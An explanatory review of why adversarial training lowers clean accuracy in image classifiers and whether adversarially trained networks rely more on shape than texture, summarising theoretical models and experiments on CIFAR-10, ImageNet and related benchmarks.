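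An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can push each weak feature against the label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.1 to −0.1, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer combination of the features escapes the problem. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

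$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%.

An example with 1,000 images shows where the 19 comes from. The strong feature is right on 950 of them and wrong on 50. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must get at least 40 of those 50 right by following the weak features over the strong one. The attack reverses the weak features. The 950 images then look exactly like unattacked images of the other class on which the strong feature is wrong, so the classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and gets at most 190 of the 950 right. On the other 50, the strong and weak features now both indicate the wrong label.

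The theorem holds for every classifier and any amount of training data. It assumes that the perturbation budget is at least twice the mean of the weak features and that the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

There is some evidence of the same mechanism in real images. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ilyas and colleagues also showed with their relabelled datasets that faint patterns in photographs carry useful information, which a robust network has to give up.

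The absence of unaltered images from training explains only part of the loss. In Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training with perturbations of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. Mixing unaltered images into every training batch raised it to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

Giving up useful patterns lowers accuracy only if the remaining ones are not good enough. They are good enough in the theory of *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, where each image consists of many patches. A few patches contain a strong robust feature, and many contain a faint non-robust one. The training dynamics depend on the strength of each patch raised to at least the third power. With the third power, one patch of strength 4 counts for 4³ = 64, while 1,000 patches of strength 1 count for 1,000, so standard training mostly learns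 the faint feature. Adversarial training suppresses the faint feature and strengthens the robust one, which is enough to classify clean images. The theory explains why standard networks are fragile, but it does not imply that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. For accuracy to fall, the robust features must also be insufficient, as in the Tsipras model, or harder to learn.

### Are real classes too close together?

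Many researchers take human vision as proof that a good robust classifier exists, because people appear to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people label only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, which also weakens the argument.

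*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. The table gives the smallest of these distances, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training images | Smallest distance between training images | Budget |
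|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, so no perturbed image can coincide with a perturbed image of another class. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever whole classes, not just samples of them, are at least $2r$ apart. It assigns each image to the class with the closest possible member. On CIFAR-10, an attacked deer would be at most 0.031 from the class of deer and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every other class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, and object that the data in the Tsipras model are not separated in this way.

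That objection is weaker than it looks, because a finite sample from the Tsipras model would pass the same test. With the numbers above, the probability that a given weak feature differs by at most 0.4 (twice the budget) between two images of opposite classes is about 0.22. The two images are that close overall only if all 900 weak features differ by at most 0.4, which has a probability of about $0.22^{900}$. In practice, every training and test set drawn from the model would be well separated, even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on the full distribution.

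The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any single value, and among 3,072 values at least one nearly always differs a lot. A dataset without near-duplicates would therefore probably pass the separation test even with random labels, which nobody could predict for new images. Separation shows that a network can fit its training images robustly, which adversarial training already does, but it is little evidence of how the network will perform on new images.

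Yang and colleagues separate whether a classifier exists from how to train it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the gap between the two can be large. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns a family of tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple algorithm learns to classify clean data from these tasks perfectly, but the existence of the robust classifier does not mean that an algorithm can learn it from data.

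### Models that are too simple

Accuracy might also fall because the network can't represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example with $n$ values, each of which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and otherwise equals its opposite. If $n$ is 22,500, the sum of the values averages 450 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 150. A classifier that predicts the sign of the sum is therefore right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.5 can shift the sum by 11,250, which makes this classifier fail completely.

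A slightly more complex classifier rounds every value to +1 or −1 before adding. Rounding undoes the attack, so the classifier is right 99.9% of the time even when attacked. Classifiers that only add up some of the values do face a trade-off, because using more values raises clean accuracy but makes them more vulnerable to attack. Someone who tried only these classifiers might wrongly conclude that the trade-off comes from the data rather than the model.

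In Nakkiran's second example, robust classification requires vastly more computation. A standard classifier can rely on a single value that reveals the label, but an attacker can erase that value. A robust classifier therefore has to compute the label from the other values, which takes exponential time.

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that Nakkiran's hypothesis explains the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, since networks already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and so seem flexible enough. But this rules out only the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a network may be large enough to memorise the 50,000 training images and still be unable to represent a robust rule that works on all the others. Experiments with larger networks give mixed support. Hou and Liu's larger network lost less clean accuracy than their smaller one on two datasets but more on the third.

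In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) place no limits on the model and compare the best robust classifier for two classes with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. They prove that the distance between their decision boundaries is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and a constant times $\varepsilon$ if it is smooth. The proof requires the class probabilities to vary smoothly near the boundary and cross there at a definite slope. The best robust classifier therefore approaches the Bayes classifier as the budget $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

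The guarantee is about distance, and even a small shift of the boundary can cause many mistakes if many images lie near it. In the Tsipras example, a typical image's weak features are only 0.1 away from the point where their average changes sign, so a shift comparable to the budget of 0.2 would be enough to make them unreliable. The theorem doesn't apply directly to that example, because the example's strong feature takes only two values. The theorem also doesn't contradict the bound from Tsipras and colleagues, which Morris and colleagues describe as covering all classifiers, not only linear ones.

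Morris and colleagues extend their result to finite data, but their proof needs the number of samples to grow roughly as $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the number of values per image and $C$ lies between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even $C = 1.5$ gives more than $10^{6900}$ images. Fewer may be enough, because this number is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, and real photographs have far more structure than the theorem assumes. Still, the result doesn't guarantee anything about networks trained on 50,000 images.

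### Too few training images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, each image is the average image for its class plus random noise. Suppose an image has 10,000 values, each with a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 5, and that the average image of one class is the negative of the other's. The classifier makes a template by averaging the training images after reversing the sign of those from the second class. To classify a new image, it multiplies each of the image's values by the matching template value and adds up the products.

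With a single training image as the template, a new image's score averages 10,000 in the right direction with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. But the template is mostly noise, and its values have an average size of about 4. An attacker who can change each value of the new image by 0.5 can shift the score by about 20,000, twice its average. Averaging 25 training images removes most of the noise from the template, so the same attacker can shift the score by only about 5,800, and nearly every attacked image keeps its correct label.

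The number of images needed for robustness in this model grows as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can reduce this number by more than a logarithmic factor. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified all of the training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images under attack.

This explains low robust accuracy better than lost clean accuracy. The template classifier has high clean accuracy whether it is trained on 1 image or 25, so Schmidt and colleagues' model has no trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Explaining the lost clean accuracy requires a further argument that training on perturbed images can make a classifier worse on ordinary ones.

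*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model with three unknown weights. The true values of the first two are 1 and 0. One training example determines the third weight but not the other two. The learning method picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the first two to zero. Fitting a second, correctly labelled example with inputs (1, 1, 0) requires the first two weights to add up to 1, so the method sets each to ½.

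The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further from its own. Test error is the sum of the squared errors in the weights, each multiplied by the variance of its input. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first, test error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. The extra example was correct and informative, but it made the model worse because the method filled in the missing information badly. This harm disappears when there are enough examples to determine all three weights.

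Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) make the same point with a curve-fitting example. Most of the data lie on a straight line, but the true function is a staircase that is flat around each point. Standard training on a few points finds the line, which is nearly right everywhere. Robust training has to fit a flat step around each training point, and with few points the resulting curve is inaccurate between and beyond them. The loss is convex, so the inaccuracy isn't caused by the optimiser getting stuck in a poor solution. As the number of points grows, robust training catches up with standard training and eventually does better.

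Studies disagree about whether more training data closes the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap shrank as the subsets grew. They expect it to vanish with enough images. In a similar earlier experiment, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes helped clean accuracy when images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but fell behind as the training set grew.

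On MNIST, the disagreement seems to be partly about optimisation. The clean accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' network fell from 99.3% to 97.4% at an l-infinity budget of 0.3. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the error on clean digits, and they attribute the difference to a better choice of starting parameters. On CIFAR-10, neither group could use more than the 50,000 available images, so both groups' predictions about unlimited data are extrapolations.

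**Overfitting.** Yang and colleagues' theorem requires a smooth classifier, one whose outputs change slowly as the pixels change. Adversarial training produces one. On CIFAR-10, they estimated the fastest change in the outputs near each test image, which averaged 26 for the adversarially trained network and 426 for the standard one. But the adversarially trained network had 99.8% clean accuracy on training images and 83.5% on test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for the standard network. The adversarially trained network's gap in robust accuracy was 50 points.

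They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.7% to 93.1% and nearly eliminated the accuracy gap between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose only from 83.5% to 85.2%, still 8.7 points below a standard network with dropout. Overfitting therefore explains part of the lost accuracy, but ordinary ways of reducing overfitting recover only a small part of it on CIFAR-10.

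In a related effect called robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images late in adversarial training but falls on the test images. According to Yang and colleagues, Rice and colleagues (2020) tried several remedies and found that only stopping early helped, and only to some degree. Robust accuracy can fall without clean accuracy falling, so robust overfitting doesn't by itself explain the loss of clean accuracy.

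### Perturbations that remove the evidence

Adversarial training assumes that a perturbed image still matches its label, but the image may show the labelled object less clearly. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) studied what they call directed attacks, which use the allowed perturbation to hide the object. They found that with few training images, adversarial training can lower accuracy even under the attack used in training.

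Their theory uses a single informative feature, equal to $r/2$ or $-r/2$ depending on the class, and many features of pure noise. The attacker can change only the informative feature. Training on attacked data is then the same as training on data with a smaller informative feature and unchanged noise. When there are fewer training images than features, the noise also separates the images by chance, so the classifier puts less weight on the informative feature and more on the noise.

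In one example, $r = 12$ and there are 1,000 features, 50 training images, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a perturbation budget of 4.5. The paper's formula for the learned weights implies that adversarial training gives the informative feature, relative to the noise, a quarter of the weight that standard training does. Clean error rises from practically zero to about 2%. Under attack, the standard classifier's error is about 2% and the adversarially trained classifier's is about 31%. The attack removes three quarters of the signal in both cases, but the adversarially trained classifier gives the signal so little weight that noise often determines the prediction.

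The experiments followed the same pattern. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, Clarysse and colleagues let the attacker black out any 2-by-2-pixel square, 0.4% of the image. On Waterbirds, which shows birds pasted onto landscape photographs, the attacker could add motion blur to the bird, or darken or brighten it, without changing the background. With 20 training images, training against either bird attack increased errors under that attack. The attack changed slightly fewer of the network's answers than after ordinary training, but mistakes on unaltered images rose by more. In the lighting experiment, training against the attack began to help at about 200 images, and on CIFAR-10 it also helped when the sample was large.

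Clarysse and colleagues contrast these visible attacks with attacks under the usual small budgets, which leave the object looking the same. Their results therefore can't show that the 8/255 budget removes class information. That budget could still plausibly remove faint details, such as the grain of a deer's coat. A CIFAR-10 network trained on all 50,000 images could also have too few examples of a rare pose or species.

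A larger perturbation can change what the image shows. Training with the old label then teaches the network to ignore a difference that matters, an error known as excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by making small changes to MNIST digits that led people to read a different digit. Because the robust networks were insensitive to these changes, they kept their original answers, which were now wrong by human judgement.

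Yang and colleagues' distances show that attacked CIFAR-10 images of different classes don't coincide, but a perturbed cat can look like a dog to people without coinciding with any dog in the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues' 90% human score suggests that strong attacks do this to a minority of images. It is less clear how often it happens during training, or how many mistakes on clean images it causes.

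### Too much effort on hard images

Some training images are hard to classify because they are unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) argues that adversarial training makes these images even harder to classify, and that the network memorises them.

The argument starts from a simple classifier that turns a score $s$ into a probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ for the correct label. During training, each image's effect on the parameters is weighted by $1-\sigma(s)$, the probability assigned to wrong labels. Suppose an easy image has a score of 5, a hard one has a score of 1, and an attack lowers both scores by 0.8. The weight rises from 0.007 to 0.015 for the easy image and from 0.27 to 0.45 for the hard one. The attack therefore adds about 0.18 to the hard image's weight and less than 0.01 to the easy one's.

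Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training, and followed the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest. When they reduced the training step size at round 100, the adversarially trained network began to fit the hard images under attack, and its robust accuracy on test images began to fall quickly. Its accuracy on the easy images stayed the same. The effect grew with the perturbation budget. Removing the hard images at round 100 improved test accuracy for both kinds of training, but adversarial training improved more.

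Removing images is an intervention, so this is fairly good evidence that memorising hard images causes robust overfitting. But the comparison used robust accuracy for the adversarially trained network and clean accuracy for the standard one, so we can't tell from it how much of the clean-accuracy loss the hard images cause.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, directly connect hard images to clean accuracy. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each attack changed the network's class scores. On average, the scores changed less for images the network got wrong under attack than for those it got right. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed the opposite, that attacks succeed on images for which the network has not yet learned to give stable scores. In a standard network tested with random noise, the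 scores did change more for the images it got wrong.

They conclude that training has pushed too hard for identical scores on these images. In their view, the network learns to treat the perturbation as noise and loses information that would help place the decision boundary. The boundary ends up too complicated and too close to the hard images, which lowers clean accuracy. They propose training the network to change its scores gradually instead.

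The measurement may have a simpler explanation. The closer an image is to the decision boundary, the smaller the change in its scores needed to change its label. Sorting the images by outcome could therefore put the small changes among the failures even if training treated every image alike. The failures also include images that the network misclassified before any attack. In a network like Lee and colleagues' baseline, which has 87.2% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy, these would make up more than a quarter of the failures. Wang and Liu's finding undermines the idea that failures simply need more training, but it is weak evidence that overtraining on them lowers clean accuracy.

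### Telling the explanations apart

Many of these accounts can be true together. A robust rule that needs a more complex network will often need more images too, and memorising hard images is one way to overfit a small dataset. If a perturbation really changes what a picture shows, the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness for that picture. The accounts conflict over whether clean accuracy would still fall with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Tsipras and colleagues' model predicts that some loss would remain, while Raghunathan and colleagues expect none.

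The results so far suggest that most of the loss on CIFAR-10 is avoidable. Hou and Liu's networks lost 9 to 11 points at 8/255 without extra data. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer, trained with 50 million generated images, is only 3.7 points below the best standard model of any kind. The transformer is also larger and was trained for longer, so the extra data can't explain all of the improvement. But CIFAR-10 itself can't make a loss of 9 points unavoidable if a robust network can come within 4 points of the best accuracy on record. Any of the causes above could explain the remaining 3.7 points.

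A clearer test would train the same network with and without adversarial perturbations on sets of 50,000, 500,000, 5 million and 50 million images, and plot the difference in clean accuracy. If the difference approached zero, the shortage of data would be the main cause. If it levelled off above zero, repeating the runs with larger networks would show whether the model was too simple. If neither more data nor more parameters reduced the loss, that would be the best evidence yet that classifying photographs requires a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

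The other two explanations need their own experiments. To test whether perturbations remove class information, researchers could ask people to label a sample of the perturbed training images, then retrain without the perturbations that changed people's answers. To test the role of hard images, they could remove the same ones from standard and adversarial training. If hard images cause the loss, the difference in clean accuracy between the two networks should shrink more than when the same number of random images is removed.

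## Do adversarially trained networks use shape more or less?

When an object's outline suggests one class and its surface suggests another, adversarially trained networks classify it by its outline far more often than standard networks do. But they aren't always better at recognising shapes. Many recognise more silhouettes than standard networks, but most gain little or nothing on line drawings, and some do worse.

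### A cat in elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, devised the cue-conflict test, the usual test of whether a network relies on shape or texture. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 images covering 16 classes using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of the resulting images has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. A standard ResNet-50 gives it a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, while people still see a cat.

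Shape preference, which most papers call shape bias, is

$$\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that match the outline and $n_{\text{texture}}$ those that match the surface. The formula ignores answers that match neither. Shape preference was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images seemed hard to recognise, for people as well as networks.

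### Three ImageNet networks

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran this test on three network designs, each with standard training and with adversarial training at an l2 budget of 3.

| Network | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Shape preference, standard | Shape preference, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
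| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.8% | 26.4% | 65.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 43.6% | 25.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 57.9% | 22.2% | 70.4% |

On average, shape preference rose from about 25% to 67%, while clean accuracy fell by 17 to 26 points.

Chen and colleagues then altered ordinary ImageNet photographs to remove either shape or texture. For each network design, they used only photographs that both versions of the network classified correctly, so every network would score 100% on the unaltered photographs. To make scrambled images, they cut each photograph into a grid of 4, 16 or 64 patches and shuffled them. Stylised images have the texture of a random picture, black-and-white images have no shades of grey, and silhouettes show only the object's filled outline. The corrupted images cover 15 common defects, such as noise, blur and fog.

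| Images | AlexNet, standard | AlexNet, adversarial | GoogLeNet, standard | GoogLeNet, adversarial | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 34.6% | 16.9% | 49.7% | 31.2% | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Stylised | 6.3% | 9.1% | 13.7% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Black-and-white | 20.1% | 35.3% | 43.5% | 44.6% | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Silhouette | 7.7% | 9.3% | 10.2% | 24.1% | 4.0% | 22.3% |
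| Corrupted | 35.1% | 44.9% | 58.3% | 38.8% | 56.9% | 48.8% |

The adversarially trained networks did much worse on scrambled images and usually better on images with little texture, as one would expect if they rely on outlines. But GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised images, although Chen and colleagues write that adversarial training helped on all three kinds of texture-poor image. AlexNet gained ten points on corrupted images, where they write that it gave no benefit. Most of that gain came from noisy images, with accuracy on one type rising from 10.8% to 56.0%. On foggy images, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 27.7% to 1.6%. Even the best network recognised fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes.

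### Smoother filters and simpler units

Chen and colleagues also examined the networks' filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image. They measured smoothness by total variation, which is lower when neighbouring weights are more alike. Adversarial training lowered the average from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. The average rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20, although the filters in the first layer did become smoother. A smooth filter averages neighbouring pixels, so random noise largely cancels out. When Chen and colleagues added noise to photographs, the first-layer outputs of the standard AlexNet became noisier, while those of the adversarially trained one barely changed.

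They used Network Dissection to find out what individual units respond to. This method compares where a unit is active with regions that people have outlined and labelled, and gives the unit the label that fits best. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training doubled the number of colour units and increased texture units by 34%, but reduced object units by 20% and units for parts of objects by 26%. AlexNet lost 30 dog units, 13 cat units and 11 person units, and gained 40 for sky and 12 for ceilings. Its units also responded to an average of 22 concepts each, down from 26.

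The adversarially trained AlexNet prefers shape even though it has more texture units than the standard one, which seems odd. To investigate, Chen and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and counted the cue-conflict images whose classification changed. Switching off texture units in the standard AlexNet affected texture classifications almost twice as much as shape classifications, while in the adversarially trained one it affected both about equally. A unit labelled "striped" may simply detect edges, which are useful for tracing an outline. A ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on images with randomised textures showed the same shift to simpler units, so it isn't specific to adversarial training.

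These counts only weakly suggest that simpler patterns replace detailed knowledge of objects, because a unit's label describes its role poorly, as the switching-off experiment shows. A network with fewer dog units could still recognise dogs by combining simpler units.

### Is it just lower accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, which might by itself change how they handle altered images. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, controlled for this by adding a standard network undertrained to a similar clean accuracy. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and Caltech-256, a set of about 30,000 photographs.

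One of their alterations, saturation, pushes every pixel value towards black or white, which removes most texture but keeps strong edges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at level 8 and 0.998 at level 1,024. The table shows results on Caltech-256. Below the first row, each score covers only photographs that the network classified correctly before the alteration.

| Images | Standard | Undertrained | Adversarial, l-infinity 8/255 |
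|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.3% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Stylised | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Saturated, level 1,024 | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Scrambled, 4 patches | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| Scrambled, 16 patches | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |

Lower accuracy can't explain the large gain on saturated images, because the undertrained network hardly gained. But it may explain much of the loss on scrambled images. With 16 patches, the adversarially trained network scored 31 points below the standard network, and the undertrained one scored 18 points below the standard. Poor results on scrambled images are therefore weaker evidence of a reliance on shape than they seem.

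Zhang and Zhu also mapped which pixels each network's answer was most sensitive to. The maps for adversarially trained networks followed the contours of objects, while those for standard networks were noisy. A network trained against attacks that move pixels instead of changing their values had maps much less like those of the other adversarially trained networks. So the contours probably come from the particular limit on changes to pixel values, not from adversarial training in general.

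Zhang and Zhu also tested the networks on filtered photographs. When they blurred the photographs to remove fine detail, an adversarially trained network scored 71.1% and the standard one 15.8%. When they kept only the fine detail, the scores were 3.6% and 16.5%. They associate coarse structure with shape and fine detail with texture, but fine detail also includes thin contours, and a blurred photograph still has large patches of colour. The results therefore fit a preference for coarse structure of any kind at least as well as a preference for shape.

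### How a higher preference can hide fewer recognised shapes

Shape preference is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, so it can rise just because a network gives fewer texture answers. In an invented example, two networks each classify 1,000 cue-conflict images. The first gives 240 shape answers, 560 texture answers and 200 that match neither, so its shape preference is 240/800, or 30%. The second gives 210 shape answers, 90 texture answers and 700 that match neither, so its shape preference is 210/300, or 70%. The second network's shape preference is more than twice as high, even though it recognises fewer shapes.

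This didn't happen on the cue-conflict images. Chen and colleagues used 1,200 of them, and each network gave a shape or texture answer for between 669 and 877. Even if the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the lowest of those totals and the standard one had the highest, the adversarially trained network would have given roughly 470 shape answers, compared with 195 for the standard one.

But a network can choose the outline's class more often because the competing texture affects it less, even if it has not become any better at recognising outlines. Images with no competing texture are a better test of outline recognition. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) collected results on several sets of such images. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50. For cue-conflict images, the outline's class counts as the correct answer.

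| Images | Standard | Adversarial, l2 3 | Adversarial, l-infinity 4/255 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 17.4% | 44.0% | 43.1% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 58.8% | 75.3% |
| Stylised | 34.4% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 47.1% |
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 87.1% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% | 91.6% |

Adversarial training clearly helped with silhouettes, but not with edge drawings or sketches. The silhouette and edge sets have only 160 images each. At the l2 budget, adversarial training led to 20 more silhouettes and three more edge drawings being classified correctly.

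Smooth filters are one possible reason for the difference. A filter might average a square of 7 by 7 pixels, for example. A black silhouette on a white background can fill the square and lower the average from 1 to 0. A line one pixel wide covers 7 of the 49 pixels and lowers the average by only a seventh. A network that has learned to ignore small differences in these averages could miss the line but still detect the silhouette.

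The gain also depends on the network. In XCiT-S12, a small transformer, adversarial training raised accuracy on cue-conflict images from 25.6% to 46.8%. But accuracy rose by only 2 points on silhouettes, and fell by 6 points on edge drawings and 9 on stylised images.

### Twelve adversarially trained models on a new test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make three objections to the cue-conflict test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. First, style transfer mixes the two cues badly. In their survey, people identified the class of the outline in 78% of cases but the class of the texture in only 42%. Second, shape preference is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much a network recognises. A network with 8% shape and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Third, the usual scoring uses only 16 classes, although the networks classify images into 1,000. When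 all 1,000 were allowed, standard convolutional networks gave the outline's class for just 4% of the images on average, compared with 20% under the usual scoring.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture separately. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes, ten that are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. Kim and colleagues rank all of a network's labels by score and find the position $r_i$ of the correct one for each image. Sensitivity to shape is the average over the $N$ shape images,

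$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

and sensitivity to texture is the same average over the texture images. A correct label in first place counts as 1, in second place as 0.5, and in hundredth place as 0.01.

They applied both tests to a standard ResNet-50 and twelve adversarially trained ones.

| Training budget | Shape preference, cue conflict | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
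|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 22% | 0.564 | 0.569 |
| l2 0.05 | 27% | 0.668 | 0.550 |
| l2 0.1 | 32% | 0.509 | 0.550 |
| l2 0.25 | 38% | 0.574 | 0.533 |
| l2 0.5 | 43% | 0.515 | 0.548 |
| l2 1 | 53% | 0.538 | 0.542 |
| l2 3 | 69% | 0.496 | 0.501 |
| l2 5 | 74% | 0.432 | 0.506 |
| l-infinity 0.5/255 | 41% | 0.607 | 0.539 |
| l-infinity 1/255 | 50% | 0.561 | 0.539 |
| l-infinity 2/255 | 58% | 0.528 | 0.511 |
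| l-infinity 4/255 | 64% | 0.501 | 0.514 |
| l-infinity 8/255 | 74% | 0.531 | 0.504 |

Shape preference rose with every increase in the budget. Shape sensitivity was below the standard network's in nine of the twelve models, though negligibly so in one of them. The model with an l2 budget of 5 is a real case of the pattern in the invented example, with more than three times the standard network's shape preference but about a quarter less shape sensitivity. The models with the smallest budget for each norm had higher shape sensitivity than the standard network. Each budget has only one network, and the drop in shape sensitivity from 0.668 to 0.509 between the two smallest l2 budgets suggests that chance differences between networks are large.

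Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't increase a network's use of either cue. That is fair for their images, but their reasoning is partly circular because they assumed in advance that adversarial training would not change shape preference, then counted the absence of a significant change as evidence that their test works. Their shape images are also line drawings, the kind of image on which Gavrikov and colleagues found almost no benefit for ResNet-50. Silhouettes might well have given a different answer.

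The lower sensitivities also don't suggest that shape was lost more than texture. At an l2 budget of 3, sensitivity to each fell by 12%. Gavrikov and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with that budget had 17% lower clean accuracy than the standard network (62.8% against 75.8%). Sensitivity and accuracy aren't strictly comparable, but this looks like a general decline.

The new test may also explain why ImageNet models with a higher shape preference had steadily lower clean accuracy in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024). When Kim and colleagues measured the two sensitivities separately, the more accurate ResNet-50s tended to be more sensitive to both cues, so shape sensitivity may not be the cause of the lower accuracy.

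### Were standard networks biased towards texture in the first place?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the usual assumption that these networks favour texture. They argue that cue-conflict images give texture an unfair advantage, because the textures also contain colours and pieces of outline, and cover the background as well as the object. People in the original study also chose their answers by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

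The point about backgrounds has some support. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) found that shape preference rose in every model tested as the background texture became fainter. On that benchmark, Kim and colleagues' adversarially trained models did not differ significantly from the standard network in shape preference.

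Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they shuffled nine large patches, which disrupts the overall outline. When they shuffled 36 small patches, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard networks rely mainly on local shape.

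The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because they removed shape much more thoroughly than texture. By their measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 patches left less than a fifth of the shape. They acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue and can introduce artefacts, such as false edges between patches. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, also tested each cue separately, but used different methods to remove shape and texture. They reached the older conclusion that convolutional networks lean towards texture, and their scores for 43 classifiers correlated strongly with those from the cue-conflict test.

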